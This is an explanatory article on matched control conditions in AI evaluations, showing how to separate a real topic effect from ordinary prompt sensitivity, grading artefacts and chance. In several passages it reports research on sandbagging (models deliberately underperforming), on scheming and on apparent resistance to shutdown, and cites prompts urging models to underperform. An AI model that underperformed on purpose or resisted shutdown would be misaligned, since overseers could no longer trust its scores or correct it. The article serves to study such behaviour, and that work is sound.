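# Matched control conditions in AI evaluations: how to tell a topic effect from an ordinary drop in score

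## What a score drop on a sensitive topic leaves open

AI language models sometimes score worse when a test involves a sensitive topic, such as a persecuted religious group or a disputed territory. The topic itself may have lowered the score, or something else that changed with it may have, such as a longer prompt or a clumsier sentence. A matched control condition helps separate these explanations. The evaluator runs the test again with a harmless topic and keeps everything else likely to affect the score as close as possible to the sensitive version.

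Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 coding tasks. An evaluator adds a line to every prompt saying that the code is for a politically sensitive group's association, and the model now solves 68. The evaluator then changes only the group, to a harmless one such as amateur beekeepers, and the model solves 70. The score fell 10 points even with the harmless group, so political sensitivity doesn't explain that part of the drop. Only the remaining 2 points, a difference of two tasks, could be a topic effect.

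An item is one question or task with a rule for marking the answer, and this test has 100 of them. The baseline is the model's score on the items before the evaluator adds anything, here 80%. A cue is wording that brings a topic into the prompt without changing the task, here the line about the group. A condition is one version of the whole test. The sensitive condition is the version with the suspect topic, and the matched control is the beekeeper version. A drop is the baseline minus the score after the change, in percentage points. The differential is the drop in the sensitive condition minus the drop in the matched control, here 12 − 10 = 2 percentage points.

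The beekeepers' 10 points are an example of prompt sensitivity, a change in a model's score when the wording, format or irrelevant context changes but the task does not. The evaluator is looking for topic-selective behaviour, a change in performance that appears with one topic but not with matched harmless ones. Neither amounts to sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation, because a model can do worse on a topic without doing so deliberately. Public claims often report a spike, a jump in the error, refusal or vulnerability rate in the sensitive condition, such as the 12 in the coding example.

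### What else can produce the drop

The rival causes are wording, length, difficulty, refusals, fallback to another model, grading and chance.

Wording can change a score even when the topic stays the same. In *Mind Your Tone* (2026), a sycophantic prompt lowered one model's score by about 10 points compared with a neutral one, while the worst tone lowered ChatGPT-4o's by about 2. Rewording can also change the task unintentionally. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical triage advice from language models, addressed this by having clinicians judge both versions of each case. The study excluded cases where the clinicians' majority verdict changed and recalculated the baseline on the remaining cases. In most comparisons, the models lost nearly as much accuracy as before the exclusions, so a change in medical content could not explain the loss.

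The evidence on length is mixed. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), adding 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of blank space lowered the performance of two small open models by at least 7% on every task, and of one of them by 48% on one task. But the kind of filler makes a large difference. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, scored 59.1% on a multiple-choice knowledge test with no filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), where each prompt held many short texts to process, adding irrelevant sentences lengthened the average text from about 136 tokens to 326, and success rates stayed broadly similar. The length of a dozen-word cue probably does little harm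 by itself, but the length of a page of background about a sensitive group might do more.

If the sensitive and harmless questions are not the same, one set may be harder than the other. Questions about a disputed massacre may be harder than questions about medieval trade because fewer people have written about the massacre. Evaluators can estimate difficulty with a statistical model. NIST, the US standards agency, demonstrated this using the results of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks, estimating the difficulty of the items as well as the accuracy of the models.

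Refusals and fallback are awkward cases because the topic may well cause them. A refusal declines all or part of the task; a soft refusal gives a partial answer. If the model in the coding example refused 12 tasks and solved 68 of the other 88, it solved 77% of what it attempted, and most of the drop comes from missing answers rather than bad code. In fallback, a deployed system hands a flagged request to a different, usually weaker, model, so the score partly reflects a model the evaluator did not mean to test. If harmless prompts seldom trigger refusals or fallback, a harmless control will not remove their effects from the differential, and the evaluator has to count them separately.

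The grader (the person, program or language model that scores the responses) can change a score even when the responses stay the same. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) found that detailed instructions made language-model graders less lenient by 28.9 points on a classification task, and that switching the grading model could shift leniency by up to 56.1 points, though accuracy rarely changed much. Using the same grader for both conditions removes most of this problem, unless the topic affects how the grader scores.

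The remaining explanation is chance, since a model that samples its answers can score differently each time it takes the same test. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) make a related point in *Lessons from a Chimp* about research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals by AI systems. They argue that perfect behaviour is the wrong null hypothesis, or expected result when nothing interesting is going on, because quirks in the input and randomness in the output produce imperfect behaviour without any bad intent. For the same reason, "no drop at all" is a poor null hypothesis when testing for a topic effect.

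### The cue design

When the topic sits in a removable line, the evaluator can give the same items first one cue and then the other. Both drops start from the same baseline, so the baseline cancels:

(80 − 68) − (80 − 70) = 70 − 68 = 2

The differential is then the control score minus the sensitive score. An evaluator could calculate it without running the plain test, but would not learn that a harmless cue alone produces 10 points of the drop.

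Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, used this design to study content moderation. They put a short introduction before each of 5,000 online comments that human annotators had not marked as toxic, then had models rate the comments for toxicity. Every flag was therefore a mistake, so a rise in the error rate corresponds to a drop in score. Every introduction had the same form (in a discussion about a topic, a person commented), and only the topic and the person changed.

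GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly flagged 0.98% of the comments when the introduction mentioned only "something" and "someone", 1.34% when it mentioned the workplace and a colleague, and 1.88% when it mentioned politics and a politician. Politics therefore added 0.90 percentage points over the neutral introduction, but only 0.54 points, or 27 comments out of 5,000, over the workplace, which is also a topic but a fairly dull one. With Llama-3.1 8B, the choice of control had the opposite effect. The workplace introduction lowered the error rate from 5.56% to 5.02%, so politics, at 6.16%, added more over the workplace introduction (1.14 points) than over the neutral one (0.60 points). Wang and colleagues ran no condition without an introduction, and their comparison did not need one. It has a small weakness, though, because the speaker changes together with the topic, and a model might react to politicians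 rather than to politics.

The same logic applies when a test adds an item to a list. *Hidden Topics* (2026) had models report how many statements on a list they agreed with, then added a sensitive statement and checked whether the average count rose. A longer list might raise the count by itself, so the researchers also tested a harmless placebo statement. Its effect was indistinguishable from zero in all three models. The researchers therefore didn't need to subtract a placebo effect and could interpret the sensitive statements' effects as responses to their content.

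### The question-set design

Often nobody can lift the topic off the item. A question about a famine that a government denies is sensitive all the way through, and swapping the famine for something harmless makes a different question with a difficulty of its own. The question-set design accepts this. The evaluator assembles a sensitive set and a harmless set and tests each one before and after some change, which could be an added instruction, a new version of the model or a translation into another language. Each set serves as its own baseline, and the differential is a difference of two drops. With invented scores:

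| | Before the change | After the change | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive questions | 74% | 61% | 13 points |
| Harmless questions | 82% | 73% | 9 points |

The differential is 13 − 9 = 4 points. The two sets were already 8 points apart before the change, perhaps because the sensitive questions were harder. Someone who looked only at the scores after the change would see a 12-point gap and might blame the topic for all of it.

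*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) used a similar design to test whether changing the host affected DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Because political questions have no agreed answer key, the researchers measured how far the model deviated from a group of comparison models. On 100 China-sensitive questions, DeepSeek-R1 deviated significantly, while a version of it on Amazon's cloud service did not. On 100 politically sensitive questions about the United States, the two versions were nearly indistinguishable and neither deviated significantly. Political control questions suited this study because the researchers wanted to know whether the model reacted to China or to politics in general. They would not have suited a claim about sensitive topics in general, because the control questions were sensitive too.

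Language can also produce a difference that looks like a topic effect. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) had DeepSeek and four Western-trained models rate the acceptability of conduct in short scenarios. DeepSeek diverged from the others on Mandarin scenarios about institutional matters such as corruption and governance. On Mandarin control scenarios the difference was not significant (p = 0.19), which counts against the idea that DeepSeek rates differently in Mandarin whatever the subject. The researchers also ran the institutional scenarios in English to check whether DeepSeek differed on that subject in any language. The divergence was strongest on the institutional scenarios in Mandarin.

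### The equal-drop assumption

Both designs assume that, without topic-selective behaviour, the score in the sensitive condition would have dropped as much as it did in the control. In the coding example, this means the sensitive line would have lowered the score by 10 points if the model had treated the group like beekeepers. In the table, it means the score on the sensitive questions would have gone from 74% to 65%. The 4 points are the difference between that 65%, which nobody observes, and the 61% the evaluator measured.

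Economists have long used this assumption, which they call parallel trends. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a group that received a treatment with the change in a group that did not. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) uses the example of Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme, which some states expanded and others did not. The assumption is that average insurance coverage would have changed equally in both groups of states if no state had expanded the programme. *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) calls the assumption untestable, because nobody can observe how the treated group would have fared without the treatment. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) points out that the assumption also depends on the scale, since trends that are parallel in wages need not be parallel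 in the logarithm of wages.

A rival cause can produce a differential if it affects the two conditions unequally. If the sensitive cue is a slightly stranger sentence than the harmless one, and the strangeness lowers the score by 2 points, the differential will be 2 even if the topic has no effect. When the conditions use different question sets, subtracting each set's baseline removes a fixed difference in difficulty, but not a difference in how much the same change lowers each set's score. An instruction to answer in one sentence may barely affect scores on simple recall questions but greatly reduce them on questions that need several steps. If the sensitive set has more multi-step questions, the differential will be positive even for a model that doesn't react to the topic. The differential can also be too small if the supposedly harmless topic lowers the model's score as well.

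### Which claims need a control

To show that "users who mention this group get worse code", an evaluation needs a baseline, enough items to rule out chance, and cues that look like what users would really write. It doesn't need a harmless control. The claim is true in the coding example, where the score drops by 12 points, and a company choosing a model for customers in that group has good reason to care about the drop whatever its cause.

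"The topic caused it" does need a control, because it is a claim about what would have happened with a different topic. So does "users who mention this group get worse code than users who mention other groups", which sounds much like the first claim but describes a difference of 2 points instead of 12. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, which tied insecure code from DeepSeek-R1 to mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, started from the premise that words irrelevant to the task should have no effect, but that premise applies equally to the mention of beekeepers.

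Summerfield and colleagues call a study descriptive if it reports how often a behaviour occurs without comparing a treatment with a control. For example, some experiments instruct a model to finish a task at all costs and also to shut itself down, and observers read any wavering as resistance to shutdown. The researchers suggest a control that creates a similar conflict by telling the model to recommend one dessert and informing it that another is better. If the model wavers just as much, contradictory instructions are the more likely explanation. The researchers concede that models change so fast that running every possible control could delay a study until its results matter much less. But a single harmless condition takes about as many model runs as the sensitive condition it checks.

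## Measuring how far scores move when the topic is harmless

The control score may depend on which harmless topic the evaluator picks. In the coding example, the differential was 2 points with the beekeeper control. If the evaluator had picked choir singers instead and the model had solved 78, the differential would have been 10. To judge either number, the evaluator has to measure how much the score varies among harmless prompts, which is the model's prompt sensitivity on this test.

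The evaluator rewrites the prompt in many ways, keeps the task fixed, and scores every version on the same items. Some researchers report the spread, which is the highest score minus the lowest. The spread can grow but never shrink as the evaluator adds versions, so a spread from 5 versions and a spread from 50 are not comparable. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between a score and the average, doesn't have this problem. Other studies report the drop in score from the original prompt to the lowest-scoring version.

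### The 76-point gap

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known figure in this literature, a gap of 76 accuracy points between prompts that differed only in formatting. They varied the separators, spacing, capitalisation and labels on answer options. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they sampled 10 formats that an ordinary user might choose.

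The 76-point spread was for LLaMA-2-13B on its most sensitive task. The median spread across tasks and models was 7.5 points. With a larger set of 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. All these models are old, so the sizes of the spreads are mostly of historical interest.

Sclar and colleagues compared LLaMA-2-13B with the larger LLaMA-2-70B under pairs of prompt formats. When one model led by at least 2 points in the first format, the other led by at least 2 points in the second about 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 items. Adding items would not have helped, because a significance test on items shows whether a difference would probably hold on other items in the same wording, not whether it would hold in another wording.

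### Is the sensitivity in the model or in the grading?

Two recent studies appear to disagree about how much of this problem remains. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on eight benchmarks, six of them multiple-choice, and altered the prompts in ways meant to preserve the correct answer. A language model checked a sample of questions with the riskiest changes and found that 99.8% kept the information needed to answer them. The table gives the drop from the original prompt to the worst version in each group of changes, in percentage points, averaged over the multiple-choice benchmarks.

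| Model | Typing errors, spacing, missing words | Characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The added-context column is the most relevant to topic effects, because a cue is also a line of added context. Adding a persona to the prompt lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 1 point, GPT-5's by about 4 and Llama 3.1 8B's by nearly 15. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark, added context lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 17.8%. Compared with that, a 12-point drop on coding tasks after someone adds a line about a persecuted group looks less striking. The typing-error column is less relevant, because the default setting gave every word an even chance of an error, and few evaluators write cues like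 that.

Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in right and wrong answers came from the prompt. They score each answer 1 or 0 and split the variance of those scores in two:

total variance = variance between items' average scores + average variance within an item

The first part is large when some items are hard and others easy in every version, and the second is large when the same item flips between right and wrong as the prompt changes. The second part made up roughly half the total for most of the open-weight models and over a quarter for the two commercial ones. These shares are upper bounds, because the researchers ran each version once and so could not separate the prompt's effect from randomness in the model's answers.

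The overall score can stay the same across versions of the prompt even when the within-item share of the variance is large. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 items in every version and solves each of the other 50 in half of the versions. Its average score is 75%, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The within-item variance is 0.25 for each of the 50 unreliable items and zero for the others, so it averages 0.125, which is two thirds of the total. But if the model fails a different 25 of the unreliable items in each version, it scores exactly 75% every time, and the spread of scores across versions is zero.

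Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each, and scored the answers in two ways. On the multiple-choice tests, the rigid method took the option the model rated most probable. The other method used a language model to judge whether the written answer meant the same as the correct one.

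On a science test called ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open model, ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates with rigid scoring, a standard deviation of 28 points. With the language-model grader, the standard deviation was half a point. Model rankings also became more consistent. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time. On GPQA Diamond, a harder science test, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50.

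A program can also do the grading. On a mathematics benchmark, Hua and colleagues used one that recognises equivalent expressions, and the rankings were about as stable as with the language-model grader (0.96 for both). Human annotators checked 600 answers from each benchmark and largely agreed with the language-model grader.

This criticism applies to the 76-point gap, since Sclar and colleagues also scored models by the probabilities of the answer options. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) may help explain why scores from that method vary so much. In the models it covers, the prompt template influenced the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, more than the question did.

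### How far the two studies conflict

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Hua and colleagues varied the wording of instructions and the format of answers, but did not test typing errors, stray quotation marks or personas. The studies overlap most on paraphrases, where Romanou and colleagues also found small drops, of at most 1.2 points for seven of their eight models. However, both teams used GPT-4o to write the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues warn that a language model may make questions easier by standardising the language. Paraphrases written by people could move scores more.

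Hua and colleagues report how much the total score moves, while the "half of the variance" in *Brittlebench* counts flips on individual items, which can cancel out in the total. For example, in the human annotations in *Flaw or Artifact?*, at least one of the 12 templates changed whether the answer was correct on 27% of the questions, even though total scores under the language-model grader barely moved. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis on training models to be less sensitive to phrasing, found a similar pattern. The interaction between the phrasing and the example accounted for 54% of the variability on individual examples, and a single template was rarely best or worst on all of them.

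Disagreement remains over GPT-5, which lost 5.7 points to paraphrases in *Brittlebench*. Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning and counted only the option that a model placed inside an answer tag. If some paraphrases led GPT-5 to answer correctly but omit the tag, part of the loss would be the kind of artefact that Hua and colleagues describe. Scoring the same responses with a more lenient grader would show whether this happened. The 5.7-point estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 12.4 points depending on which benchmarks go into the average.

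More reasoning doesn't seem to remove the sensitivity. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step, typing errors, missing words and extra spaces still lowered its score by an average of 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 without step-by-step reasoning.

Both studies support measuring how much scores vary across harmless prompts on the same test used to look for a topic effect. Neither provides a figure that would transfer to another model, benchmark or grader. *Flaw or Artifact?* also supports fixing the grading first, since a standard deviation of 28 points among harmless prompts would hide even a large topic effect. A language-model grader also needs its instructions held constant, because *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found no wording of the grader's prompt that was consistently best across datasets.

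### When unrelated text does the same damage

Harmless text can also account for a drop in score that seems to have an obvious cause. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, Farmanfarmaian (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, competition mathematics problems along with four wrong solutions to each. Over 220 such sets, built from 55 problems, the model answered 17.3% correctly, compared with 29.1% when it saw only the problem. The natural explanation is that the wrong solutions misled it, but the overlap between its wrong answers and those shown overstates the evidence for this. When the model saw the solutions, 88.5% of its wrong answers matched one of theirs, but 42% matched even when it had not seen them, because the model tends to repeat its own mistakes.

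Farmanfarmaian then replaced the four solutions with similarly long solutions to other problems. This long-context placebo lowered accuracy to 12.7%, which is 16.4 points below the fresh attempt. The relevant solutions had lowered it by 11.8 points. The differential is about −4.5 points (95% interval −11.8 to +1.8), so this experiment provides no evidence that relevant mistakes do more harm than irrelevant text.

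It also doesn't show that the two do equal harm, because the interval is too wide, and it doesn't identify what lowered the accuracy. The prompts with wrong solutions averaged about 18,700 tokens, against 218 for the problem alone, and they also turned the task into reviewing other people's work. The displayed answers may have had their own effect, since 104 of the 192 wrong answers in the placebo condition matched an answer to some other problem. Farmanfarmaian leaves all these explanations open. The result covers one small model and one kind of task, but it shows that a content-based explanation can look convincing until someone tries content that should not matter.

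### Building a reference distribution

An evaluator can write roughly 20 harmless variants of the sensitive prompt and score them all. These scores form a reference distribution that shows how the model performs when the topic is harmless. The evaluator can then check where the sensitive prompt's score falls in that distribution.

The variants should differ from one another in the same ways that the sensitive prompt differs from any one of them. For the coding test, each variant should add a line about a harmless group, similar in length and form to the line in the sensitive prompt. The evaluator might combine five groups with four wordings to make twenty variants. Using twenty versions of the plain task instead would probably give too narrow a distribution, because it would leave out the effect of adding a line. If the variants were full of typing errors, the distribution would be too wide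 to reveal a topic effect. The methods for matching a single control closely also apply to each variant.

Suppose the 20 variants of the coding test give these scores out of 100, from lowest to highest:

69, 70, 71, 72, 72, 73, 73, 74, 74, 74, 75, 75, 75, 76, 76, 76, 77, 77, 78, 79

The scores with the 20 harmless lines average 74.3, with a standard deviation of 2.6. The model scored 80 on the plain task, so adding a harmless line lowers the score by about 6 points on average. If the model scores 71 with the sensitive line, the drop is 9 points, but that doesn't support a claim about the topic, because three of the harmless variants also scored 71 or lower. A score of 62 would be stronger evidence of a topic effect, since it is 7 points below the worst harmless variant and more than 12 below the average.

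Rank gives a simple way to put a probability on this. If the sensitive line affected the model no differently from a harmless one, each of the 21 scores would be equally likely to be the lowest, ignoring ties. The sensitive score would then come last by chance 1 time in 21, or about 4.8%. For a sensitive score of 71, the chance of a rank at least that low is 4 in 21, or 19%, because three harmless scores are also at or below 71.

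The calculation depends on some choices that the evaluator should make before looking at the scores. An evaluator who would have been equally interested in an unusually high score should double the 4.8%. Trying five sensitive lines and reporting the worst gives a much weaker result than it seems, because one of those five will have the lowest of the 25 scores 20% of the time by chance. Every variant also needs the same number of runs. If the evaluator averages each harmless score over ten runs but runs the sensitive prompt only once, the sensitive score will be noisier than the others and more likely to be extreme by chance.

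With 20 harmless variants, ranking can't give a probability below 4.8%, however low the sensitive score is. Reaching 1% would take 99 variants. Ranking also ignores the size of the gap, so the 68 from the original coding example would come last, just as a 62 would, even though it is only one task below the worst harmless variant. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier findings that scores are especially noisy when there is little data or the model samples its answers at random. On 100 items, a one-task gap could easily disappear on a second run. An evaluator with a 68 should run more items and more variants before drawing any conclusion about the topic.

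The reference distribution applies only to the model it was measured on. Sclar and colleagues found that the formats that worked well for one model were only weakly related to those that worked well for another, so an evaluator comparing two models needs to score the harmless variants on both.

### What a topic effect looks like

A score of 62 shows that one particular sentence lowers the model's score more than 20 harmless sentences did. The topic may be responsible, or the model may stumble over an odd combination of that group's name and that wording. The evaluator can separate these by putting the sensitive group into all four wordings. In this invented example, two models have the same harmless scores, averaged over the five harmless groups and rounded:

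| Added line | Harmless groups | Sensitive group, model A | Sensitive group, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code is for the group's association | 74 | 62 | 62 |
| Members of the group will use the program | 75 | 74 | 64 |
| The group's newsletter will print the code | 73 | 74 | 62 |
| A volunteer from the group asked for the code | 75 | 75 | 64 |

Model A scores 12 points lower in the first wording and about the same as the harmless average in the others. That is prompt sensitivity, even though the triggering sentence mentions a sensitive group. Model B scores 11 or 12 points lower in every wording, while harmless groups in the same wordings do not produce the loss, which is the pattern to expect from topic-selective behaviour. An evaluator who tested only the first wording would have reported the same result for both models.

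The evidence for a topic effect is stronger if scores fall further as the topic becomes more explicit. The evaluator might first name only the region where the group lives, then the group, then the group and the government's campaign against it. Scores of 71, 62 and 55 would fit a reaction to the topic. But the lines also get longer and stranger for a coding prompt, and adding more of almost anything to a prompt can lower a score. Romanou and colleagues found that accuracy fell fairly steadily as they added typing errors, which have no topic. The evaluator therefore needs a matching series for the harmless groups, ending with something like the beekeepers' quarrel with the council over hive permits. If those scores stay near 74 throughout, length and strangeness become much less likely explanations.

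A flat series doesn't rule out a topic effect. A model might react fully to the group's name and not react further to the details, in which case the second and third lines would have about the same score.

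## Choosing a matched control

Suppose the evaluator of the coding test adds this line to every prompt: "The code is for an association of Uyghur exiles in Munich." In the control, the line becomes "The code is for an association of amateur beekeepers in Munich." Both lines have 11 words and the same structure, but the groups differ in several ways. The Chinese government treats Uyghur exile groups as a threat. The exiles also belong to an ethnic minority, live far from home and have probably suffered. Any of these differences could lower the score on the exile prompts.

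Before writing a control, the evaluator therefore has to describe the suspected feature narrowly enough that another person could tell whether a given line has it. "The Chinese government treats the group as a threat" is narrow enough, but people will disagree about which lines "the topic is sensitive" covers.

The next step is to list everything else that could move the score. For the coding test, the list might look like this:

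| What could move the score | How the two conditions could differ | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Exiles may need to hide their identities, so the model adds encryption and makes more mistakes | Specify the program fully, so that neither line suggests extra features |
| Difficulty | Each line comes with its own coding tasks | Use the same tasks with both lines |
| Length | One line describes its group at length | Keep the lines within a word or two of each other |
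| Tone | One line brings persecution to mind and the other a hobby | Add another control with an equally grave subject |
| Answer format | One line mentions a newsletter, so the model wraps the code in an article | State the answer format in the task itself |
| Detail the user seems to want | One user sounds like a beginner and the other like an engineer | Give both users the same role and purpose |

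The evaluator then copies the sensitive line and replaces as few words as possible. Two sentences written from scratch may read more naturally, but they will differ in unplanned ways.

### A user who seems to want less

The factor in the last row of the table is easy to overlook, and it confounded an early version of an otherwise careful experiment. In 2026, researchers looked for sandbagging in models that nobody had trained or instructed to underperform. They suspected that models give worse help to users who appear to be evil. One test asked models to review the scientific literature on a topic. At first, the sensitive prompts resembled "I'm writing a racist tweet" and the controls "I'm writing a professional report". A tweet needs one or two facts and a report needs many, so a model could write less for the racist user simply because that user seemed to want less. The researchers then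 told the language model that wrote the prompts to avoid such differences.

Their main experiment used HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which models answer requests for medical advice. For each of 494 requests, the researchers generated two paraphrases that asked the same medical question, one from a malicious user and one from a control user. In one pair, the user's 76-year-old husband has woken up slurring his words and drooling. The malicious user noticed this while sorting fake receipts for charity donations they had been pocketing, and the control user noticed it while sorting pledge receipts for a charity drive they had been organising. The paperwork doesn't affect what to do about a possible stroke. The added sentence has 16 words in both versions, and 13 of them are the same.

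HealthBench attaches a list of criteria to each request, with points for good advice and deductions for bad. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum. The researchers dropped a pair if the model refused either version, said it would help only partly, or discussed ethics at least as much as medicine. Exclusions like these can bias a comparison. They ran everything four times and averaged the results.

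Models scored lower on the malicious versions because their answers were shorter and made fewer points, though the effects were small and the results were not always consistent. The advice they did give was no worse. To check this, the researchers had a language model pick out the statements on which the two answers contradicted each other and then judge each statement on its own. Neither version was consistently more accurate. HealthBench probably makes a loss of detail look more serious than it is, because many of its criteria reward arguably relevant side issues, and longer answers tend to score higher.

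The literature reviews showed a similar but less consistent pattern. Models cited fewer papers and made fewer claims when the user was malicious, but the share of cited papers that were invented and the share of claims that the cited papers supported did not change consistently.

Two other tests found no loss of performance. In one, models answered multiple-choice questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards for a user who appeared to be a terrorist or criminal. The researchers resampled each answer until the model complied, and dropped the questions on which it never did. Accuracy was no lower than in the control, with the apparent exception of two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which put their answers in the wrong format more often for malicious users (p = 6 × 10⁻¹³ and p = 0.011). The difference disappeared among correctly formatted answers,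 and no other model family showed it. Marking the badly formatted answers as wrong would have made the formatting errors look like a loss of knowledge.

In the other test, the researchers asked three open models to write code that trains a neural network or a statistical model. Both versions of each prompt specified the same data and measure of success. The researchers ran the code and found no difference in how well the trained models performed. They describe this test as small and low-effort, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

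The researchers doubt that they have found sandbagging in the full sense. A partial refusal might not be explicit, and their exclusions would not catch it. They got similar results with open models that other people had modified not to refuse. This is some evidence that refusals aren't the whole explanation, though even those models still refuse occasionally. The results also changed little when the researchers dropped every answer that mentioned ethics. They say they can't guarantee that they have found every confounder (a rival cause that changes along with the suspected one).

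One of their published examples suggests that the tweet-and-report problem may not have gone away completely. Both users have bet a friend £100 about the reliability of eyewitness memory and want to know what the research shows. The malicious user adds that they used to make their money from people who couldn't stop gambling, one of whom lost his family and slept in his car. The control user adds that the friend and his brother spent most of an hour arguing with them about the bet. The passages are similar in length, at 61 and 54 words, but the control user may seem to want more studies to help win the argument. The malicious version is also much sadder. The medical pair has neither problem, and a single example doesn't show how many other pairs have them.

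### Pairs of cues or separate sets of questions

All these pairs keep the same question and change only what surrounds it. An evaluator who needs separate sets of sensitive and harmless questions has far more to match, as psychologists discovered with the emotional Stroop task. In this task, people name the ink colour of each word while ignoring the word itself. They often take longer over negative words such as "death" than over neutral words such as "pen". Researchers took the delay as a sign that emotion captures attention.

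In 2006, Larsen, Mercer and Balota examined the 1,033 words that 32 of these studies had used. They found that the negative words were longer and rarer than the neutral ones and had fewer neighbours, which are words that differ by a single letter. Each of these properties can slow people down. Ferré, Sánchez-Carmona and colleagues (2024), in *How does emotional content influence visual word recognition?*, describe this finding as a turning point. Larsen, Mercer and Balota also looked up how quickly people had recognised the same words in a different task, deciding whether a string of letters is a word. People were slower on the negative words there too, but the delay disappeared once the researchers accounted for length, frequency and neighbours.

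The classic Stroop task avoids this problem, as *A Controlled Approach to the Emotional Dilution of the Stroop Effect* explains. It uses the same four colour names in both conditions, printed in the matching ink in one and in a different ink in the other. If "yellow" is slow to read, it is slow in both. The emotional version can't reuse its words, because a word can't be negative in one condition and neutral in the other. Cue pairs keep the same items in both conditions, as the classic task does, but separate question sets have the same weakness as the emotional version.

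A suspected effect may still be real even if the controls were poorly matched. *Event-Related Potential Correlates of Valence, Arousal, and Subjective Significance* points out that the emotional Stroop effect also appeared in experiments whose words did not differ in frequency. In a later paper, *Not All Negative Words Slow Down Lexical Decision and Naming Speed*, Larsen, Mercer and colleagues claim only that most studies overestimate any slowdown. When Ferré and colleagues pooled 21 studies of the word-recognition task, they found no reliable difference between negative and neutral words (a standardised difference of −0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.23 to 0.06). But *Emotion and Language*, which covered 12,658 words and controlled for many of their properties, found that the more positive a word was, the faster people recognised it. With better matching, the effect was smaller and less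 consistent than the early studies had suggested.

Cue pairs are therefore easier to defend in an AI evaluation. Every task serves as its own control, and the evaluator has only a dozen words to match. But cue pairs show only whether mentioning the topic matters. A model might write equally good code for Uyghur exiles and beekeepers and still give evasive answers about Xinjiang, the region most Uyghurs come from. The cue may also look out of place, since few people tell a coding assistant which association a program is for.

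A claim about a model's answers on Xinjiang needs separate question sets, because these test how the model handles the topic itself. The evaluator then has to match the questions on everything in the list, starting with the type of task. Chaudhary (2026) found in *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness* that the same kind of prompt urging a model to underperform lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 93.8 points on arithmetic and by 13.7 points on a multiple-choice knowledge test.

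Evaluators can compromise by using a template, such as "In what year did the protests in [place] begin, and what did the protesters demand?" Changing only the place keeps the skill, length and answer format almost constant. But people have written more about some protests than others, so the evaluator still has to check that the questions are equally difficult.

### Checking the match

Length is the easiest property to check. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (Bao and Srikumar, 2026) tests whether language models share human illusions about time. Models read pairs of short passages about events that last equally long and chose the one that would feel longer. A longer passage might itself feel longer, so the two had to match in length. The researchers generated 10,000 pairs and had a language model paraphrase each one three times. They discarded a pair if every paraphrased passage differed from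 its source by more than seven words. From the remaining paraphrases, they kept the version whose two passages were closest in length. This left 6,684 pairs, with a median gap of two words.

The seven-word limit kept the paraphrases close to their originals but didn't directly limit the length gap between the two passages of a pair. Neither number is a general standard, since two extra words matter more in a 10-word line than in a 100-word passage. For longer texts, a length ratio is easier to compare, such as 1.13 for the two gambling passages of 61 and 54 words. The evaluator should also count tokens, because a tokeniser may split a rare name such as "Uyghur" into several pieces and leave a common word whole.

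Other surface features need a statistical check. Bao and Srikumar measured 15 lexical and semantic properties of their passages and included the differences in a regression alongside the feature they were studying. If surface differences had explained the models' choices, the estimated effect of that feature would have shrunk towards zero. Instead, its estimated effect on the probability of choosing a passage changed by at most 0.06. The same check works for cue pairs if the evaluator has enough of them, but five pairs are too few for a regression with 15 measures.

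*Dissociating different temporal stages of emotional word processing by feature-based attention* shows how to report a match. Its table compares negative and neutral words, listing nouns and adjectives separately, with 30 words in each group. Average length ranges only from 7.80 to 7.93 letters, and average frequency from 867 to 883 per million. Valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant a word is, clearly differs between the negative and neutral words, as intended.

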